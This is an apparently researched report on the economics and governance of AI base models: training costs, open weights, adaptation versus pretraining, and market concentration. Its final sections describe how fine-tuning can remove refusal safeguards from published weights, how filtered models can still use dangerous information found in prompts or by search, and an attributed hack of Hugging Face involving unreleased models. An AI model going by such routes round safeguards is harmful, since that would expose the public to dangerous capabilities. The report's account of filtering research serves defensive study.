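Investors currently cover much of the bill. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax, which publishes its models' weights, had expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, about six times its revenue of $53 million. Z.ai, which also publishes weights, had expenses of $312 million in the first half of that year, about twelve times its revenue of $27 million.

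### Why do developers release weights anyway?

Published weights attract attention, users and investors. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says that Chinese developers of open models emphasize benchmark scores slightly more than comparable American companies do, because a reputation for keeping up with the frontier is "crucial to fundraising and adoption". Releasing a free model is an effective way to build that reputation because anyone can test it.

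Some developers that give away a base model's weights can recover part of its value through other products. *The finances of AI* lists five sources of income for Chinese AI companies: consumer apps, access to models, work for businesses and governments, licensing fees, and indirect income from cloud computing and advertising. A cloud company can give a model away and still charge customers for the computers that run it. Nvidia has a similar reason to publish its Nemotron models, since more use of AI means more demand for its chips.

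Giving away an older base model also costs its owner less than the original price suggests. If rivals could match a $100 million model for $17 million a year later, publishing it at that point would save each of them at most $17 million in computation, and less if another free model is nearly as good. The owner can still keep newer and stronger models private.

Developers who have these reasons to train a base model may still be unable to pay for it as base models get more expensive. *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading companies at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Interconnects expected Chinese developers of open models to be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and expected the effect on their models' abilities to appear three to nine months later.

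The essay also expects new ways of funding open models, as governments and companies decide that relying on one commercial supplier is too risky. In the example with 100 companies, each would gain by contributing $1 million, if they could all agree to. Falling costs make such an agreement easier, because a group willing to accept last year's level of performance needs to raise much less, though it would have to raise money again for the next base model.

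## Who builds on other developers' models, and who trains their own?

By the cost rule, a software company with millions of users should train its own base model, and a legal publisher with a few thousand should adapt someone else's. Cursor and Thomson Reuters roughly follow this rule. But companies and governments also train base models for reasons that are hard to price, such as independence from foreign suppliers, though an adapted model would sometimes have served them just as well.

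### Cursor's move to a new base model

Cursor did well by adapting another developer's model before it changed its approach. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding ability. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each running in its maker's coding tool. The average task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

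But Cursor was short of computing power. In April 2026, before Composer 2.5 came out, it announced a partnership with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI (now SpaceXAI). Cursor wrote that every increase in computing power had made its models more capable, but that "we've been bottlenecked by compute". The deal let Cursor train on xAI's Colossus computers and gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work.

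SpaceX announced on 16 June that it would buy Cursor. The same day, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described a new model at the company's first conference. According to 凤凰网's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026), he said that it had 1.5 trillion weights and that Cursor had trained it from scratch on more than 100,000 GPUs, using 10 to 20 times as much computation as before. If he was comparing it with Cursor's share of the computation for Composer 2.5, the new model took between 3 and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

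Truell said training from scratch gave Cursor control of every variable and let it tune the model more closely to its most important workloads. He also wanted a general model instead of a coding specialist, because a software engineer's job includes reading logs, timing programs and clicking through an application to test it.

The model came out on 8 July as Grok 4.5, under SpaceXAI's brand. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* describes a "new pretrained mixture-of-experts model" that was then trained further on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data. This counts as training from scratch, but it doesn't show that Cursor could have done it alone, since SpaceXAI had been pretraining Grok models for years. Cursor's most distinctive contribution seems to have been the data for the later stage, which it could also have used to continue training K2.5.

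Grok 4.5 was good at coding but did not clearly overtake the leaders. NeuronFeed's *xAI launches Grok 4.5 with 62% DeepSWE score* reports that it came third on one software engineering test, with 62% against 66.1% for Claude Fable and 64.3% for GPT-5.5. It came first on another, SWE Marathon, with 29% against 26% for Opus 4.8. Composer 2.5 had also been slightly behind the leaders, though on different tests and against older competitors. Cursor left its own benchmark out of the comparison because Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase.

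Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $0.50 and $2.50 for Composer 2.5. Cursor therefore kept Composer 2.5 on sale and promised more models of its size.

SpaceX completed the purchase in August. Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's computing power would let it build "stronger models that are also more economical to run". By November, the two companies had released Grok 4.7, built on another new base model that was larger than Grok 4.6's. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the new model scored 37.6% on long command-line tasks, compared with 20.3% for Grok 4.6 and 57.9% for Fable 5.1. The companies had also made the reinforcement learning longer and harder, so the larger base may account for only part of the gain over Grok 4.6.

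Cursor's history is evidence that a company can outgrow other developers' base models, but it doesn't add to the number of companies that pretrain, because Cursor got its own base model by joining a company that was already training them.

### Companies that still adapt

Most companies with specialised models still adapt existing models. Examples listed by Forrester, a technology research firm, include Thomson Reuters' Thomson model, Harvey's Tenet for legal work, a model for underwriters at the insurance company Travelers, and marketing models from the software company Optimizely. Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT company, has tuned models for Hindi and other languages. These companies have data that their competitors lack, and adaptation lets them use it without paying to train a model from scratch.

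A few companies have moved in the opposite direction from Cursor and stopped work on their own models. Databricks, which sells data software, stopped developing DBRX, its general model, because it cost too much. ServiceNow, which makes software for company IT departments, stopped updating its model and now supports other developers' models.

Harvey has room to improve on general models, which score low on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark. The Grok 4.7 announcement lists scores of 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.7% for Fable 5.1 and 19.6% for Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7's higher score shows that the developer of a general model can also make it much better at legal work by working on it. A company that adapts other developers' models has to stay ahead of such improvements.

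Apple is an unusual case because it can easily afford to pretrain, and has done so. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's foundation models would be based on Google's Gemini. This could mean that Apple will train Gemini's weights further or use Gemini as a teacher for smaller models. Either way, Apple has chosen to rely on a competitor for the most expensive part of the work, at least for now.

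### New companies that pretrain

In China, more large companies from outside the AI industry have begun to pretrain their own models. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa, October 2026) compared this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all developing language models from scratch. The Chinese counterparts appear to be the video game maker miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan.

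Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion weights, is the largest model yet trained on Chinese chips, according to Shen (2026) in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 was the most used model in July on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Big AI keeps making the same mistake about Chinese AI companies* (2026). It had handled 9.77 trillion tokens, compared with 7.3 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

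These companies may pretrain their own models to reduce running costs. MiMo-V2.5 handled more than half as many tokens on this one service as Moonshot used to pretrain K2, so a design that is cheaper to run could save Xiaomi a lot. The companies may also want the reputation of having a strong model of their own. Fear of foreign suppliers can't explain their decision, since they could download excellent Chinese models for free.

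### Saudi Arabia commissions an adapted model

Governments usually cite independence when they fund national models, but they disagree about whether it requires training a new base model. In September 2026, Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced humain-m3, an Arabic model with 428 billion weights that is based on MiniMax-M3, a Chinese open-weight model. Liu (2026) reports in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* that its continued pretraining used more than a trillion tokens of Arabic.

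Humain seems to have bought both the base model and its adaptation from MiniMax. Its announcement, published by GDN Online, describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* reports Humain's claim that humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven Arabic tests, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison with MiniMax-M3's score before the Arabic training would be more useful, because it would show how much that training added.

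Adaptation was probably the right choice for a model this large. If Longpre and colleagues' formula holds at larger sizes, training a model with 20 billion weights from scratch would beat adapting one only after about 650 billion to 1.3 trillion tokens of a single language. A trillion tokens of Arabic would be roughly enough at that size, but too little for a much larger model.

Humain had earlier taken the opposite approach. Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia's Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier* presented its previous model, ALLaM 34B, as a break with "adapting foreign technologies". That model had 34 billion weights and was trained on more than 500 billion tokens of Arabic. MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches 428B-Parameter Arabic AI Model With Minimax* (2026) reports that humain-m3 is more than ten times as large, but that Humain plans to publish its weights under MiniMax's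 licence.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea's government chose a stricter definition of independence. In June 2025 it announced a contest to develop a national model, and in August it picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) explain in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that the government supplies computing power and data and eliminates teams about every six months until two remain. They put the total budget at about $350 million.

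According to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, guidance from Korea's science ministry required a domestic model whose developers had done everything from design to pretraining, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. But AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* notes that some in the industry read the rules as allowing external components.

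The dispute began on 1 January 2026, when Seokhyun Ko, who runs a rival AI company, accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). His evidence was that the two models' layer-normalisation weights, which rescale the signals passing through the network, were up to 96.8% similar.

Ko had used cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers:

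similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the *a*'s, and |b| is the same for the *b*'s. Two lists in the same proportions score 1, and unrelated lists of positive and negative numbers usually score near 0. But layer-normalisation weights normally start at 1 and tend to stay positive, so they score high even in unrelated models. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a similarity of 0.98. If we subtract the starting value of 1 from every number, the similarity falls to −0.5.

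Upstage's chief executive made a similar objection, and the company opened its training records at a public session the next day. Ko apologised on 3 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. By then people were examining the other teams' models too.

| Team | What it had reportedly borrowed | Result in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | Nothing in dispute | Advanced in first place |
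| SK Telecom | Code for running the model, linked to DeepSeek | Advanced |
| Upstage | Code for running the model, from Zhipu AI | Advanced |
| Naver Cloud | Trained vision and audio components | Disqualified |
| NC AI | Nothing in dispute | Eliminated on performance |

The code that SK Telecom and Upstage were said to have used runs a finished model and contains no trained weights. Naver, however, had used trained weights. Its vision component was 99.5% similar to Qwen's, and Naver acknowledged the source. Kan and colleagues trace its audio component to Qwen as well, while 黎, in *韩国“AI大赛”引争议,5款模型中3款“独立性”存疑*, mentions similarities to both Alibaba's and OpenAI's products.

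Ryu Je-myeong, the vice minister in charge, said using outside components was common, but Naver had left the weights frozen and done no training of its own. In a transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), he said teams should do the training themselves "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience". The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) adds that the ministry expected a team to reset the weights of any existing model and rebuild them with its own data.

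Naver replied that it had comparable components of its own and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. It accepted the decision and is developing a model with 500 billion weights outside the contest, according to Edaily. The ministry's rule is reasonable for a contest, since testing Naver's image skills would partly have meant testing Alibaba's work. But the ministry made the rule clear only after the teams had submitted their models.

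### A from-scratch model for $15 million

Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees, took the empty place in the contest. It developed its own network design and tokenizer. Kan and colleagues estimate that its model, Motif 3, cost only about $15 million in computation, including experiments, and call it the best open model from outside China. Cursor's share of the training for Composer 2 would have cost more than twice as much at the Olmo 3 run's prices. Pretraining can therefore be cheaper than heavy adaptation if the developer accepts a weaker model.

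In August, the ministry eliminated Motif anyway. Motif had the best benchmark scores but the lowest marks from expert reviewers and users, and scored 65.8 points overall. SK Telecom scored 70.6, Upstage 69.9 and LG 69.0 (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*). Kan and colleagues criticise the user tests because users knew which company had made each model, which could have favoured well-known companies.

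None of the teams came close to matching the world's best models. The government wanted a model with 95% of their performance. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026) reports that this would have required more than 57 points on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Motif 3 scored 47, while the leading American models scored between 61 and 63. The ministry is now considering funding a single large model.

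Even in this contest, one team, Upstage, reused some old weights. Its paper, *Solar Open2 250B*, reports that the company started its second-round model with weights from its own first-round model, though only 2.3% of them carried over to the new design.

### Switzerland and Singapore

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre trained a national model, Apertus, from scratch. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages and published the training data and code. They also removed text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even if the text had been gathered before the request.

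The larger version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train (by the 6*ND* formula), six times as much as Olmo 3. Adapting Qwen or Llama would have taken much less compute, but the Swiss developers could not have used further training to find out what was in the original data or to remove everything the model had learned from it.

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has moved from pretraining its own models to adapting other developers'. It trained its first SEA-LION models, for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch in 2023. They had at most 7 billion weights and used a tokenizer made for the region. It has built later versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. This lets it spend its budget on the region's languages and switch to another developer's model when a better one comes out, but it gives up control over what the model learns in pretraining.

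### Which reasons require a new base?

Developers usually have several reasons at once, and some of them are much better arguments for pretraining than others.

| Reason for pretraining | Example | Could adaptation have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from suppliers | South Korea | Partly: downloaded weights are safe, but future versions aren't |
| A neglected language | SEA-LION's first version | Usually |
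| Known and permitted training data | Apertus | Only with a base that meets the same standard |
| Skills | South Korea | Partly |
| Prestige | South Korea, perhaps Meituan and Xiaomi | Rarely |
| Lower running costs | Perhaps Xiaomi | Often, by choosing or pruning a smaller base |
| Control over the design | Cursor | Only within the limits of the old design |

Kan and colleagues make the strongest case for independence from other developers. They point out that the American government temporarily banned Fable 5 and argue that developers who publish weights today may stop. An organisation that must keep its data on its own computers could then be using a 2027 model in 2028. They conclude that the only complete solution is to pretrain a model and run it on one's own chips.

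This argument assumes that the new model will be good enough. If Motif 3 is the best that a country can make, its hospitals and companies might still be better off with a stronger foreign model that they have already downloaded. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University in Seoul, argues that what matters is the right to modify and run a model independently, whoever trained it first. But if good weights stopped being available, a country that had never pretrained a model would need time to learn how. A modest pretraining programme is therefore useful as insurance, even if most people use adapted models in the meantime.

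The skills gained by training from scratch are part of the same insurance. A team that adapts models learns a lot about data, testing and reinforcement learning, but not how to choose a network design or keep a months-long pretraining run stable. Humain may have gained even less experience if MiniMax did most of the work on humain-m3.

Cursor's wish for control is harder to judge. A new base let it and SpaceXAI choose the model's size, design and original data mix, which they could not have done by adapting K2.5. Evidence from small models also suggests that specialist data helps more when it is part of pretraining from the start. But Cursor says its own data came after the new base had been pretrained, so it may not have gained that benefit. To find out what the new base added, Cursor would have to train K2.5, or a newer open model, with the same data and reinforcement learning as Grok 4.5.

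## How concentrated is base-model training?

Companies that adapt a model have more choice when more organisations can train a strong base and more of those organisations let outsiders use the weights.

### Counting the developers

Any count depends on how strong a model has to be. One reasonable cut-off is ten points below the best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is slightly more than the average gap between the best open and closed models since January 2026, which Epoch AI puts at eight points. By May 2026, at least seven developers had a model above the cut-off:

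| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | Closed |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | Closed |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 | Closed |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | Closed |
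| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | Open |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so developers near the cut-off could fall on either side. Lowering the cut-off by five points adds xAI and DeepSeek, whose older models scored 147.4 and 146.5. Amazon has since released a strong open-weight model called Ergo. Including these three brings the total to ten developers, six American and four Chinese.

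The index doesn't record which developers trained from scratch. All ten have pretrained models at some point, but a company can keep quiet about starting from someone else's weights, as Cursor did at first.

A lower standard gives a much larger number. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), an OECD policy brief, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Many of these developers are far behind the leaders, and the count doesn't separate those that pretrain their own models from those that adapt existing ones.

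The brief also counts developers on what it calls the economic frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model offers the same quality for less money. The number of developers on the frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and each typically stayed for only a few months. A weak model can qualify if it is cheap enough, so these eight aren't necessarily the developers with the strongest base models.

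### What do people build on?

Most evidence about which base models people choose comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models there and linked derived models to the ones they came from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned and 13 were compressed copies, so a large family doesn't always mean a lot of adaptation.

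FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most direct descendants of any model. A developer can therefore supply a very popular base model without being near the frontier of language modeling.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from the same site between June 2020 and August 2025. One of their measures of concentration was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the market shares:

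HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If five developers each have 20% of the downloads, the index is 5 × 0.2², or 0.20. If one has 60% and the other four have 10% each, it is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 0.40.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration fell steeply after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. In 2025, concentration began to rise again as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen became popular. Among models less than a year old, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%.

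Those national shares understate how much people rely on both countries' base models. More than 22% of the downloads went to three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, for instance by compressing them to run on a laptop. One of the most downloaded new models was a repackaged copy of Wan 2.1, a video generator from Alibaba, and its downloads counted toward the total of the group that repackaged it. When Longpre and colleagues credited downloads to the original developer instead, Chinese developers still gained ground.

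### What the download figures miss

Download counts can overstate how much a model is used. For example, one popular program for running language models automatically downloads an old Meta model whenever its developers test their code, although hardly anyone uses the model. To reduce such effects, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads, and in much of the analysis left out downloads of models more than a year old.

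Download counts can also understate a model's use, and no filter can correct for that. A company can serve millions of people with a product built on a base model it downloaded once. If it keeps the derived model private, as Cursor did with Composer 2, that model never appears on Hugging Face.

Download counts also mostly reflect small models, so they are weak evidence of who could supply a base for a leading product. Half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million weights or fewer, less than a two-thousandth of the size of Kimi K2.5.

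Family trees include only the links that developers choose to record, and they leave out distillation. They can also inflate the count of independent base models. For example, Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen 1.5 as unrelated because Alibaba published each as a separate base model.

The amount of text that models process is a closer measure of their use. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese developers had made seven of them. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data, partly because it favours models that customers can't easily get elsewhere. Someone who wants only Claude, for example, can buy it directly from Anthropic.

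### How far behind are open models?

A developer that relies on open bases gives up whatever lead the closed models have. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that lead by finding the first public closed model to match an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

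The lag depends on the day it is measured. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out. It also covers only scores that open models have already reached. Claude Fable 5.2 has already scored 368, and nobody can tell yet how long open models will take to match that.

Epoch AI avoids some of this variation by averaging over time. It found an average lag of about four months since January 2026. The corresponding gap of eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

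Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. Across 17 tests, the gap in mid-2026 was about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in the training data. Even if a developer removes them, it can build reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble a well-known test, which raises the score without improving the model as much at other work. Developers of open models may do this more, since they depend heavily on test scores to attract users and investors.

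The private tests could also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck. So the gap may be smaller than eight to ten months, but it is probably larger than four months for a company whose work doesn't resemble the public tests.

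### Is the gap closing?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that open models are catching up with closed ones faster than before. They divide recent history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Each catch-up took about half as long as the one before. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and in the current era of coding agents, Moonshot took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5.

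But closed models were also coming out faster. Cloutier and colleagues put the average time between leading releases at 120 days in the reasoning era and 51 days in the current one. Measured in releases, open models took about two to catch up with o1-preview and nearly three to catch up with Opus 4.5. Each new release may now be a smaller step, but the halving could mostly reflect a faster pace across the whole field.

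Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, sees no meaningful trend towards parity between open and closed models. In February 2026 he estimated that open models were consistently about six months behind, and he thought a lag of six to nine months was the most likely future. This is his judgement, and he builds open models himself and would presumably like them to win.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Open models have matched or beaten closed ones at building websites. On a test of professional knowledge work, however, Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The chance that the better model wins a comparison is

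P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where *d* is the difference in points. For a difference of 92, this is about 63%, so Kimi K3 would still win more than a third of the comparisons.

A company that adapts an open model falls further behind in general ability while it does its own training. Cursor launched Composer 2 about two months after Moonshot published K2.5, the open model that Cursor adapted.

### Why theory predicts few producers

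Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. This is a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several could. Training a base costs a great deal, but serving another customer costs little, so the average cost falls as sales grow:

average cost = F / q + c

*F* is the fixed cost of the model, *q* is the amount sold, and *c* is the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose two companies each spend $100 million on a base model and then $1 for every million tokens they generate. If one sells 100 trillion tokens, its average cost is $2 per million. If the other sells 10 trillion, its average cost is $11. The larger company can make a profit charging $3 per million, while its rival would lose money at that price.

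The same base model can also serve many industries, which spreads the fixed cost further. Vipra and Korinek add that the first company to succeed gets an advantage with customers, and that chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce. They expected strong competition among developers of weaker models, where costs are lower.

At the time, OpenAI was clearly ahead with GPT-4. A little over a year later, the same economists, Korinek and Vipra (2024), reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 in users' blind comparisons. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Competition at the frontier was fierce, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

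Since then, the OECD's count of developers has kept rising, and by May 2026 the top four companies on Epoch AI's index were within five points of one another. Nothing like a monopoly has appeared. One reason may be that costs have grown more slowly than in the simple extrapolation that Korinek and Vipra wrote could lead to trillion-dollar models by 2030. The largest known training runs in mid-2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

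The theory could still turn out to be right, because companies in a price war can't recover the cost of training their base models. If the two companies in the example offered equally good models, each would undercut the other until the price was close to $1 per million tokens, and neither would recover any of its $100 million. Companies can keep taking such losses only while investors expect large profits later. If investors lose patience, the developers with the least revenue will have to stop training base models, as Databricks did with DBRX.

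Computing power could also become more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15% to 20% between them, but their share was growing. Suppose they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. After *t* years, their share is

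20% × (4/3)^t

which is about 41% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. This is an illustration and not a forecast, since it requires two companies to keep growing at an extraordinary rate. But it describes a way for the market to become concentrated even if training methods stay public, because other developers would struggle to get enough chips.

### Could bases become a commodity?

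The opposing view is that base models are becoming a commodity, meaning that suppliers' versions are equally good and buyers choose mainly on price. Intercom's chief executive made this argument about pretraining. Falling prices give it some support. The OECD estimates that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

Customers don't yet treat the models as interchangeable, though. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its coding agent widely in May 2025, even though much cheaper open models were available. Lambert's explanation is that open models make a task cheap once they can do it well, but by then the closed models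 can do something more valuable that nobody else offers.

The view that base models are a commodity fits last year's abilities better than this year's. A company whose needs stay the same will have more and more adequate base models to choose from, but only a few suppliers will serve a company that competes on the newest abilities.

Memory chips are largely interchangeable, yet three companies make most of the world's supply because the factories are so expensive. Base models could likewise become cheap and similar but still come from only a few companies.

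### What could end the supply of open weights?

For companies that adapt models, how few developers publish their models matters more than how few developers there are. Lack of money could force some to stop publishing, and others may decide that their best models are too valuable to give away.

Since September 2025, Alibaba has offered its largest models, starting with Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service. Bloomberg reported that it did the same with Qwen4-Max in November 2026. Companies can therefore no longer build on Alibaba's best models. The effect is limited because Alibaba still publishes smaller models, which account for most of Qwen's popularity as a base.

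After years of publishing its Llama models, Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026, but later released a version called Muse Spark Open.

Developers can also publish weights with conditions. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* lists several. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and MiniMax M3 has a similar limit of $20 million a year. These terms would hardly affect a hospital or a start-up, but they let the developer charge the largest users, who benefit most from free weights. Courts have tested few of these licences. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derived models had a different licence from their parent, often a looser one, which may breach the original terms.

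A government could restrict open models too. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, companies would depend mainly on American developers for new releases. Going by Raschka's figures, the best open model would then be roughly six months behind the frontier instead of three. The lag would have been longer before Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. If American developers stopped too, the best open base model would fall another month behind each month, as long as closed models kept improving.

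## What can the maker of a base model control in what others build?

With a revenue limit like Kimi K3's, the maker of a base model tries to keep some control over it after publishing it. The maker can also refuse access, choose what the model learns, or rely on the law. Some of these methods remain much more effective than others after someone adapts the model.

### Refusing access

A company that offers its model only as an online service can stop serving a customer at any time. In June 2025, Anthropic did this to Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was buying the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf's chief executive, Varun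 Mohan, said his company had less than five days' notice before it lost nearly all the capacity it bought directly from Anthropic, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*.

A customer that fine-tunes a closed model through its maker's service is just as exposed, because the adapted weights stay on the maker's computers. But a maker can't take back weights it has published. If Moonshot had had a dispute with Cursor over Composer 2, it could have sued over the licence or kept its next model private, but Cursor would still have had a copy of K2.5. For the same reason, a maker that discovers a dangerous flaw in a published model can release a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

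A maker has the most control over a model it never releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others think the companies should stop training new ones. One suggestion is to keep the model inside the company and let outsiders benefit through products for particular fields, such as science.

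If that happened, other companies could adapt only older or weaker models. They could train on the strongest models' answers only when those answers reached them through those products. The gap of a few months between open and closed models would also understate how far behind these companies were, because it is measured only on models the public can use.

A model can itself cause harm even if its maker keeps it private. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

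### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after its initial training. Anyone who has the weights can weaken this safeguard by fine-tuning, and a company adapting the model for an innocent purpose can weaken it by accident. If the model never learned the dangerous material, whoever adapts it would have to teach it that material.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they removed text about areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their simplest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of all documents. In a more selective version, a small language model read the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and put the harmless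 ones back. This version of the filter took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on tests of the removed topics and about as well on unrelated tests. The filtering held up through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed, whereas safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models, so filtering is also useful when the person adapting the model means no harm.

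But 300 million tokens is only about one eighteen-hundredth of the models' pretraining data, and Cursor put about three times as much computation into Composer 2 as Moonshot had put into the base model. The experiment shows that filtering can withstand further training by someone with a small budget, but not whether it can withstand someone with Cursor's resources and enough of the missing text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find and use what its maker had removed. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

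Moonshot tried something similar on a much larger model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
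| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

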